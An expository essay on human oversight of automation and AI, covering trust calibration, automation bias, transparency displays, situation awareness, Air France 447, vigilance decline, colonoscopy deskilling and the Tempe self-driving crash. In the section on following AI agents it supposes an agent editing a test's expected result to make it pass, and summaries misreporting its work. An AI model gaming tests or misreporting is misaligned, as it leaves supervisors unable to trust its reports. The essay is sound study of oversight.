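Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the advice is wrong. The bird-watchers' corrections exceeded their mistaken overrulings by 17 points, while for people reading hotel reviews, mistaken overrulings exceeded corrections by 4 points. The review readers' accuracy was 55%, barely better than a coin toss, so they had little basis for choosing when to overrule the machine. This is a problem for anyone who wants a human supervisor as a safeguard, because the better the machine is relative to the person, the less likely the person's interventions are to improve its answers.

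A better machine may also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI system read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. So a person's *a* and *b* can change when *p* does.

Disuse also occurs. The same review reports that doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

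There were reasons to hope for better results with newer systems. Vaccaro and colleagues found a loss of 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, but a gain of 0.19 in tasks where they created something, such as text or images. The gain was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly different from the loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the data show no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022 and 2023.

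An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did not bear out that hope. It covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so individual numbers may contain errors. A bigger weakness is that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI system working alone, and experiments that do so may differ from the rest.

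These results show that having a person accept or reject each answer is, on average, a poor way to raise the accuracy of a machine that already outperforms that person. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis had people make the final decision after input from the AI. The results don't show that people should leave the loop. Where the law or ethics requires a person to decide, the fair comparison is between that person with AI and the same person working alone, and AI usually helps.

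Dividing the work between people and AI may give better results. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In the update, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, whether measured against people alone or against the better of the person and the AI working alone. The researchers warn that this finding is exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

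### Can stated uncertainty, explanations or training help?

If people cannot tell right advice from wrong, the machine could flag the answers it is unsure of. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 American graduates from outside medicine. Each judged a language model's answers to eight hard medical questions, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw one uncertainty score for each answer, a third saw scores for the steps of the argument, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red. Everyone could open links or search the web.

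| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Scores for steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Highlighting words raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, but acceptance rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers. Since half the answers were wrong, the two changes cancelled out. If the model had been right nine times in ten, the same shift would have raised accuracy by about 5 points, even though people would have been no better at telling which advice was wrong.

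The scores for steps had a different side effect. People in that group opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no scores, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear display of uncertainty can make outside checking feel unnecessary. But checking matters most when the display is wrong, and these scores came from the model, which often assigns high confidence to its mistakes. If a model does this for half its errors, its scores give the supervisor a reason to stop looking for errors. A better-calibrated model might give a better result.

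Explanations have a similar weakness. Dzindolet and colleagues found that telling students why the aid might err made them rely on it more, even when it did not deserve it. Knowing the reason for an occasional error can make all the other answers seem safer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, found that explanations based on examples or on the features behind an answer generally failed to improve people's judgment of when to rely on AI. It also notes that several researchers have reported explanations causing over-reliance. This can happen with language models because they can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one.

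In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, they were associated with larger improvements over people alone, but the researchers do not report that explanations helped human-machine combinations beat the better of the person or the machine alone. Explanations would produce this pattern if they simply persuaded people to accept more advice from a superior machine, though other causes could too.

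Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer another answer. They went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and asked whether participants had been able to learn. In a typical study people did one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and nobody told them which answers were right. Only 10 papers included any feedback on outcomes. The re-analysis compared combinations with the better of the two as before:

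| Explanations | Outcome feedback | Difference from the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Yes | Yes | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

When people received explanations but no feedback, human-machine combinations clearly did worse than the better of the human or machine alone. When people received both, the combinations tended to do better, but that estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. No study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call the result tentative, but it is plausible, because people can see from an explanation what information the machine used and learn from feedback when that information is a good guide.

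Of these remedies, feedback addresses calibration most directly because it shows people how often the machine is right, but it is hard to provide outside a laboratory. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a programmer may discover a fault in an agent's code months after approving it. Training people on past cases with known answers avoids this problem if the machine and the work have not changed much since.

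Professional experience only partly protects against misplaced trust in a machine. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience reduced the effect without removing it. Accepting a machine's output despite evidence against it is called automation bias, and here the evidence was in the mammograms. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, report better results when clinicians are trained to question AI output, a narrower skill than medical expertise, and the system supplies evidence for its recommendations.

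Warning people about a machine's limits in advance has had small effects. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British adults 15 predictions each from an AI system that classifies skin lesions. Some participants got only basic information beforehand, while others saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions. A further group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the prediction. This warning shifted people's ratings of individual predictions compared with the basic-information group, but had no reliable effect on their answers to a general trust questionnaire.

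Ventura and colleagues found that the set of 15 cases a person saw mattered far more than the introduction. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how far ratings of individual predictions were from the system's actual performance, but only about 6% of the variation in the raw ratings. Part of the 31% must arise because the system was right more often in some sets than in others, so even a person who gave every prediction the same rating would be closer to the truth in one set than in another.

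People's calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases. They never saw the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from, which fits Berger and colleagues' account.

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's has a better record. Raees and Papangelis list this technique, a form of "cognitive forcing", among the few that improved appropriate reliance, along with giving a second opinion. The drawback is that the person has to do the task herself each time, when the machine is often there to save her that work.

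### What should researchers measure?

Much of this evidence depends on what the experimenters chose to measure, and researchers have disagreed about that for years. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, since a person may report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with her, whether she is right or wrong. The two want researchers to check whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice in each decision.

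The measures in use differ in how much they reveal.

| Measure | What researchers count | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often the final answer matches the advice | Whether the advice was right |
| Switching | How often people change their first answer after seeing the advice | Whether the change was an improvement |
| Over-reliance | How often people accept wrong advice (*b*) | Whether they would have made the same mistake alone |
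| Under-reliance | How often people reject right advice (1 − *a*) | Whether they had first reached the right answer alone |
| Relative AI reliance | How often people switch when they were wrong and the advice is right | What they would do if they saw the advice first |
| Relative self-reliance | How often people hold firm when they were right and the advice is wrong | What they would do if they saw the advice first |

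The two relative measures come closest to showing whether people can tell good advice from bad, but they leave out every case in which the person and the machine start with the same answer. If both are wrong, nobody corrects the mistake, and this may be the most dangerous case for a safety supervisor.

They also require people to answer before seeing the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. This is the same cognitive forcing that reduces over-reliance, so the experiments may make people look better than they would be at work, where the machine's answer is usually already on the screen. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used novices, so the results may not carry over to pilots or doctors.

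In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Benk and Sokol raise the deeper objection that aiming at calibrated trust makes people and AI systems worse at adjusting to each other's goals and ways of seeing a problem. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter, so she takes it. The path has no trees for shelter, and she slips on wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's answer was justified, but which path was shorter was not what she most needed to know.

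Calibrating trust requires a right answer to compare the machine's answer with, and a goal and options that stay fixed. Benk and Sokol call problems that meet these conditions "small-world". In "large-world" problems, people may not know all the options or may still be working out what they want, and the machine's advice can change what they want. Benk and Sokol would like AI systems to help people frame the problem and choose a way of deciding, as well as pick among the options.

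This is a good argument that calibration has limits, and it applies to AI agents. A programmer can check whether an agent's code passes the tests, but even if it passes them all, she may have asked for the wrong program. The argument is less convincing as a claim that trust hinders anything. Benk and Sokol present no experiment, and they accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems and that trust is not irrelevant. The hiker also still needs to know whether the tool is right about the length of the path, because framing her problem well won't help much if she believes false answers.

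Trust is still worth measuring alongside reliance because it often predicts what people will do. In Ebinger and colleagues' simulator, trust fell along with use of the automation, and in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, beliefs about accuracy drove the decision to delegate. Trust can also change when reliance is fixed. If an employer requires staff to use an AI tool, the log will show full use even if they don't believe its output, and a questionnaire may be the only warning before they find a way around it.

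Trust also helps explain reliance. Two supervisors with identical logs may have approved the same wrong action for different reasons: one believed the machine, and the other had forty more approvals to get through. Evidence about the machine's errors might help the first, but the second needs more time or fewer approvals.

General questionnaires seem to be the wrong tool for checking whether trust matches a machine's ability, since Ventura and colleagues found them less sensitive than ratings of single predictions. Their participants barely distinguished between trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and ratings of the three had correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Researchers would therefore lose little by asking a supervisor, case by case, how likely she thinks the machine is to be right. Unlike a trust score, her estimates can be compared directly with how often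 the machine is right. If she gives 90% to a hundred answers and 70 of them are correct, she overtrusts the machine by 20 points. If her estimates are no higher for the right answers than for the wrong ones, they have no resolution.

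## Can a person and a machine share an understanding of the situation?

A supervisor who knows that her machine is right nine times in ten still has to notice when it is wrong. Well-calibrated trust isn't enough for this because it concerns how the machine usually performs, so she also needs situation awareness.

### Three levels of awareness

The standard account comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, who divided situation awareness into perceiving what matters, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Endsley's office published while she was the service's chief scientist, numbers these levels 1 to 3. The supervisor of the seabed vehicle is at level 1 if she sees that its battery is at 40%. She reaches level 2 if she realises that the trip back to the ship will use 30%, and level 3 if she works out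 that, at the present rate, the vehicle will have only enough power left to get back in twenty minutes' time. She could read every gauge correctly and remain at level 1 because she didn't combine the readings.

Endsley measures awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). People do their job in a simulator until the experimenter freezes it without warning and blanks the screens. They answer questions from memory, such as how deep the vehicle is (level 1), whether it has enough power for its task (level 2) and where it will be in five minutes (level 3). The experimenter scores each level separately by comparing the answers with the simulator's record, then restarts the task and later freezes it again.

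Comparing answers with a record avoids relying on people's own ratings of their awareness, since those who had lost track without noticing would rate themselves highly. But SAGAT requires freezing the task, which is impossible in a real flight, and it relies on memory. A supervisor who can't recall the battery level may have been coping well by checking the gauge when she needed to.

### Shared awareness and mental models

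The U.S. Air Force report defines shared awareness as the degree to which team members have the same awareness of what they both need to know for their decisions. They don't need to know all the same things. For example, a crane operator working with an underwater vehicle needs to know when it will surface but can ignore its sonar settings.

High individual scores don't guarantee shared awareness. Suppose the supervisor and the vehicle both need the answers to the same ten questions, and each has eight right. If they are wrong about the same two, they share eight right answers, but neither can correct the other. If they are wrong about different questions, they share only six, but comparing answers could help them get all ten right.

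A mental model is a person's working idea of how a thing behaves. It changes with training and experience, while awareness changes from minute to minute. The supervisor may know exactly how much power the vehicle has and still misjudge the situation because she wrongly believes that it turns back by itself at 30%. The vehicle may in turn have a model of her, such as an assumption that she answers messages within a minute.

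Even people looking at the same screens in the same room can disagree about what is going on, because they have different goals and mental models. The U.S. Air Force expects greater differences between a person and a machine, since the machine may collect different data through its own sensors and interpret them with a computer model unlike the supervisor's mental model. Each side therefore has to share its interpretation of the data and what it expects to happen, as well as the raw data.

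### What each side has to communicate

A shared understanding requires the machine to display its current goal, its assumptions, its current and next actions, and how reliable its data are. The supervisor has to tell the machine her own goals and plans, and update them when they change. In one example from the Air Force report, a pilot decides to abandon a landing and go around while the automation is still trying to land. The two will work against each other even if both have accurate information about the aircraft's height and speed.

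The second direction seems to be harder. Abbass and colleagues report that Sycara and Lewis identified communicating human intent as the greatest obstacle to effective teams of people and machines. Sycara and Lewis also found that these teams, like teams of people, depend on members being able to predict one another, share an understanding and adapt to one another.

Intent is the obstacle because a person's intentions are mostly unspoken, and some form only when a choice comes up, whereas an engineer can have a machine display any variable it stores. The supervisor who sends the vehicle to find a flight recorder has probably not considered whether she would risk losing the vehicle to get it. A study of nuclear power plant crews by Joe and colleagues, which Abbass and colleagues also summarise, suggests that people have a milder form of this problem with each other. One of its principles for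 good teamwork is to remember that each member's mental model is unique and that shared ones are difficult to create.

### Displays that show a machine's reasoning

Most research has gone into the other direction, from machine to person. Designers call a machine transparent if people can see what it is doing and why. The best-known guide to building such displays is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT, by Jessie Chen and colleagues. It adapts Endsley's three levels to what a machine should show:

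| Level | What the machine shows | Seabed vehicle | AI agent repairing a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current actions and plans | Turning east towards echo 7 | Editing the payments code |
| 2 | Its reasoning | Echo 7 is the right size for a recorder | The fault occurs only with foreign currencies |
| 3 | The outcomes it projects | Arrival in 12 minutes with 35% of the battery left | Payments will work, but refunds may need another change |

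Chen and colleagues tested the model in simulations of a robotic squad member for soldiers and of a system for managing several unmanned vehicles. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports that, across the studies, people did their tasks better and considered the machines more trustworthy as the machines became more transparent.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) shows in more detail what such a display can do. In its experiment, 131 students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the students saw only how the program had assessed the importance of these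 factors. For the other half, they also saw how it had made its calculations, which conditions it had taken into account and how it predicted those conditions would affect each vehicle.

With the fuller display, the students were better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Although they had more to look at, they also decided faster and reported a lower workload, probably because they did not have to combine the conditions with the vehicles' scores in their heads.

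About half the students also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. This made no overall difference. When the stated confidence was lower, the students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, so they became more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. The fuller display gave them something to check the advice against.

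Transparency can benefit professionals too. Van de Merwe, in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, studied automatic systems that keep ships from colliding. In one experiment, 34 navigators interpreted such a system's behaviour in 16 traffic situations, using displays that showed differing amounts of its decisions, plans, reasoning and input data. More transparency improved their situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. However, they took longer to comprehend the system's decisions, which matters a good deal when another ship is approaching.

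Extra information can also do harm. In an experiment with a simulated convoy, a software agent suggested route changes to people who knew little about the surrounding area. Seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept its suggestions complacently. But when the experimenters added ambiguous information, people became complacent again and performed worse, and their trust matched the agent's reliability less well. People may go along with the machine when they cannot interpret what they see.

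Reviewers have reached different conclusions about automation transparency. Van de Merwe and two colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found that, with transparency, situation awareness and performance tended to improve without added workload when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task and the design of the display. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

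These verdicts are compatible because a collection of experiments can lean in a favourable direction and still be too small or too varied to establish an average effect. "Transparency" also covers displays as different as a line of text and a map of projected routes, so an average over all of them would be of limited use to a designer. The experiments more strongly support the narrower claim that people judge a machine's proposals better when they can see the particular facts and forecasts each proposal depends on.

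### Air France 447

In these experiments, the machine was working and people knew which decision they had to make. The crew of Air France flight 447 had neither advantage. On the night of 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving one co-pilot flying and the other monitoring.

At 2:10 and 5 seconds, the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers had detected that the readings conflicted. The automatic control of engine thrust also disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "normal law", in which computers keep the aircraft from stalling, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. (An aircraft stalls when air meets the wings at too steep an angle and they lose much of their lift.) An alarm drew the pilots' attention to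 the autopilot. Messages then appeared listing other consequences of the fault, but there was no message that the airspeed readings conflicted.

The pilot flying took over and raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed steeply and slowed. The monitoring pilot remarked that the speed readings were lost and read out the change to alternate law. Neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent, but he gave no height or angle to aim for. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb.

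At 2:10:51, the stall warning came on and sounded for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose, and the aircraft began to fall from about 38,000 feet. The monitoring pilot briefly took control, and the pilot flying took it back without announcing it.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was at roughly 35,000 feet, the same height as when he left, but was now falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. He had not seen the climb, and the stall warning had just stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. The measured airspeed had fallen below 60 knots, the speed under which the computers treated the measurements of the wings' angle as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, as he should have, the measurements became valid and the warning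 came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. The recording ends at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

In Endsley's terms, the pilots lost level 2 (comprehension) before they lost level 1 (perception). They noticed within seconds that the speed readings had gone, but they never understood that the aircraft was stalling. The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He said at one point that he had the impression of speed, and the messages had given a maximum speed but no minimum. He may also have shared a common belief that an A330 could not stall, which is a fair mental model of the aircraft in normal law but a dangerous one in alternate law.

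The automation's displays may have strengthened the mistake. The flight director is a pair of crossbars on the pilot's screen that show where to point the nose. The crossbars vanished when the speed readings failed and reappeared without any action by the crew. By then the flight director was in a different mode, and the crossbars were directing the pilots to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. Nobody called out the change of mode. The pilots also had little shared awareness, because neither could easily see how the other was moving his control stick and the pilot flying never said what he was trying to do.

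A message that named the conflicting airspeeds would have directed the crew to the right procedure, but it would not have solved everything. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude, and other crews who had lost their speed readings in cruise had also tended to dismiss the stall warning. Investigators therefore expected that other pilots might react as these two first did. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors focused on alleged failures by the companies, including poor training and not following up earlier sensor faults. A French appeals court convicted both companies in May 2026, and both said they would appeal.

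### Following an AI agent

An AI agent can give its supervisor far more to read than a cockpit gives a pilot. It can record every file it opens, every command it runs and pages of reasoning in between. If the agent takes 300 actions in an afternoon and the supervisor needs ten seconds to read each one, she will spend 50 minutes reading, and most of what she learns will be at level 1. She will still have to work out what the actions mean together, as the monitoring pilot on flight 447 was trying to do with his list of messages.

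A six-line plan takes a minute to read and can cover all three of Chen and colleagues' levels. It also comes before the work, when corrections take little effort, and it helps with Sycara and Lewis's obstacle because it shows the supervisor how the agent has interpreted her request. For example, she might ask an agent to make a failing test pass, intending it to repair the program. If one line of the plan is to change the result that the test expects, she can see at once that the agent has misunderstood her. In a log, the same edit might come after more than 200 other actions, where she could easily miss it.

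But a plan shows only what the agent intends to do, and the work may turn out differently. The U.S. Air Force report also cites evidence that people lose awareness when they queue a long sequence of tasks for a machine. It adds that people generally find it easier to keep track of automation when it gathers information or carries out actions than when it generates options and chooses among them. An AI agent often does all of these. A supervisor who approves a plan in the morning and comes back in the evening may be in much the same position as the captain returning to the cockpit, so the agent should at least report when it departs from the plan, and why.

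Having the agent summarise what it did may not give the supervisor an accurate picture, because the agent bases its summary on the same understanding of the task that guided its work. If it mistook the live customer database for a test copy, it will report that it cleared out test data. Gonzalez and colleagues warn more generally that explanations an AI system produces after the fact can be incomplete or misleading. A summary also directs the supervisor's attention towards some events and away from others. The Air Force report advises against automation that does this unless it is highly reliable, because people have great difficulty compensating for bad cues. The report also warns that people can overestimate a machine's abilities if it talks glibly.

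A tidy display can also discourage checking, as the step-by-step uncertainty scores did in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, where people judged short written answers. Someone following an agent through hours of work has more to check and, if anything, more reason to welcome a neat account of it.

Logs are still essential as evidence, as long as a separate program writes them and the agent cannot edit them. The supervisor can then read the short summary and check its most important claims against the logs. A claim that all the tests passed, for example, should link to the output of the test run, where she can also see whether the agent changed any of the tests.

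### Does a machine have any awareness to share?

One may object that it is a mistake to speak of sharing here, because Endsley's definition is about perceiving and understanding, and a program that compares a battery reading with a threshold arguably does neither. On this view, the supervisor of the seabed vehicle has situation awareness while the vehicle only stores numbers, and calling the awareness shared invites the overestimate that the Air Force warns about.

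The usual reply is that coordination needs only compatible predictions. A driver approaching a traffic light expects red to follow amber, and engineers set the length of the amber phase using an estimate of how long drivers take to react and brake. These expectations are compatible, so the cars stop in time, though nobody thinks the light is aware of anything. The U.S. Air Force report similarly calls for machines with a "situation model", which it describes as analogous to human awareness, and for people and machines to be able to predict each other. Gonzalez and colleagues likewise describe AI systems as teammates but deny that this implies human-like agency.

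The reply seems good enough for designing displays. SAGAT's questions about the future already test whether a supervisor can predict her machine, and an engineer can test the machine's predictions of her in the same way, without settling whether it is aware of anything. But the predictions also have to be right about the world. For part of flight 447's last minutes, the crossbars indicated that the nose should be raised and the pilot was raising it, so his actions matched the display while the aircraft stalled.

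Predictions based on habit are also fragile. Suppose the seabed vehicle has learned from fifty searches that its supervisor calls it back when the battery reaches 35%, so it now turns round at that point without waiting for her message. It will predict her correctly until a search in which the recorder is in view at 35% and she would have let it continue to 31%.

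## What happens to people who supervise machines for a long time?

Fifty searches change the supervisor as well as the vehicle. If they all went well, she has spent many hours watching and hardly any steering. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the consequences, mostly using examples from industrial plants where people monitored automatic controls.

### The ironies of automation

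Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The supervisor is left to do whatever the designer can't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years only watching may perform like a beginner again. She will then also struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from her own corrections. Yet people usually take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual.

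Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried most about the next generation of supervisors. Those of her day had once run their plants by hand and still relied on that experience, which their successors would never get.

Supervisors also have to catch up when they take over. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who responds to an alarm doesn't have that time, as with the captain of flight 447, who had less than three minutes.

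A supervisor cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, because the company installed the computer to decide faster and take more into account than a person can. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. Some operators seem to have wanted the practice. At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were there to stop them.

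### Vigilance, complacency and slow recovery

Bainbridge's paper is an argument and contains no new experiment. It combines several effects that psychologists have studied separately.

The oldest finding is that vigilance declines. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in equal steps for two hours and respond whenever it made an occasional double jump. They missed about 16% of these in the first half hour, 26% in the second, and slightly more after that. Bainbridge concluded from this work that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. That is a little strong, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end, but a supervisor who misses a quarter of all failures is still a poor safeguard.

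Adding an alarm doesn't remove the need for human monitoring, because someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also dismissed the old practice of making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Complacency is failing to check a machine that has seemed to be working well. A complacent supervisor doesn't look at the evidence, unlike the radiologists who showed automation bias when they followed wrong suggestions with the evidence in front of them.

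The classic experiment on complacency is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the gauges for faults, and they had to catch any fault that the program missed. The program's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant program were much worse at catching its failures than the others.

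*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report from the same group (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives more detail on a version with 24 people. There were 16 faults in every ten-minute block. The constant program missed two per block for half of its supervisors and seven per block for the other half, while the variable program switched between two and seven. People with the variable program were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with the constant program caught far fewer, and the gap widened with time. When the program stopped working for the last 20 minutes, they improved but still caught fewer faults than the variable group.

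Whether the constant program missed two faults or seven made no significant difference. The people with the variable program also saw no more failures on average than the two constant groups combined. Changes in reliability apparently did more to keep people checking than the number of failures did.

Their neglect may have been partly sensible, since the experimenters had told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, and a missed fault corrected itself after ten seconds. In the 1993 experiments, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught failures very well, however steady the program was. This kind of complacency therefore depends on having other work to do. Most supervisors of AI agents have other work, since freeing them for it is usually the reason for having the agent.

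Passive monitoring can also slow people down after they notice a failure. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people a car navigation task with an expert system that made varying amounts of the decisions. When the system failed, people for whom it had made every decision took longer to decide for themselves. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as people who had worked by hand, but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because these people had been receiving information without having to use it. Some designers therefore want machines to hand tasks back from time to time to keep people engaged.

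### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

Skills usually fade over months or years, which makes their loss hard to study in a laboratory. Hospitals keep records of how well doctors perform, so researchers can study the loss there instead. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

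In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

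Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and a lot else changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways the records don't show, and the doctors were busier. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as you would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

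Another result in the study suggests that something besides lost skill was involved. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also lower than the 28.4% they had found earlier without it, though this difference could be due to chance. If the AI was helping and the patients were similar, the rate should have gone up. Either the patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were searching less carefully even with the AI on.

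Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be a change in attention more than in skill, and it might be quicker to reverse. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the effect "skill reallocation". They think doctors may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about what they find. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating.

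Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

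| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better while they had the AI. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. But the study was small enough to miss a moderate effect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2.

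A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), also found no decline. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre where half the rooms had AI. In the rooms without it, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

These studies don't establish that experts lose the ability to find adenomas when they use AI. They also provide little evidence about Bainbridge's worry, which was about people who never learn to work unaided. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that such training improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but it covered only six doctors. Learning with a system that points at growths may be good practice in recognising them, though this may not be true of an AI agent that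 does the whole job out of sight.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own driving software and employed a supervisor, known in the industry as a safety driver, to sit at the wheel and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence, based on the car's data and a camera that faced the driver:

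| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects something in the road | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Classifies it by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
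| 0.02 | Travelling at about 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

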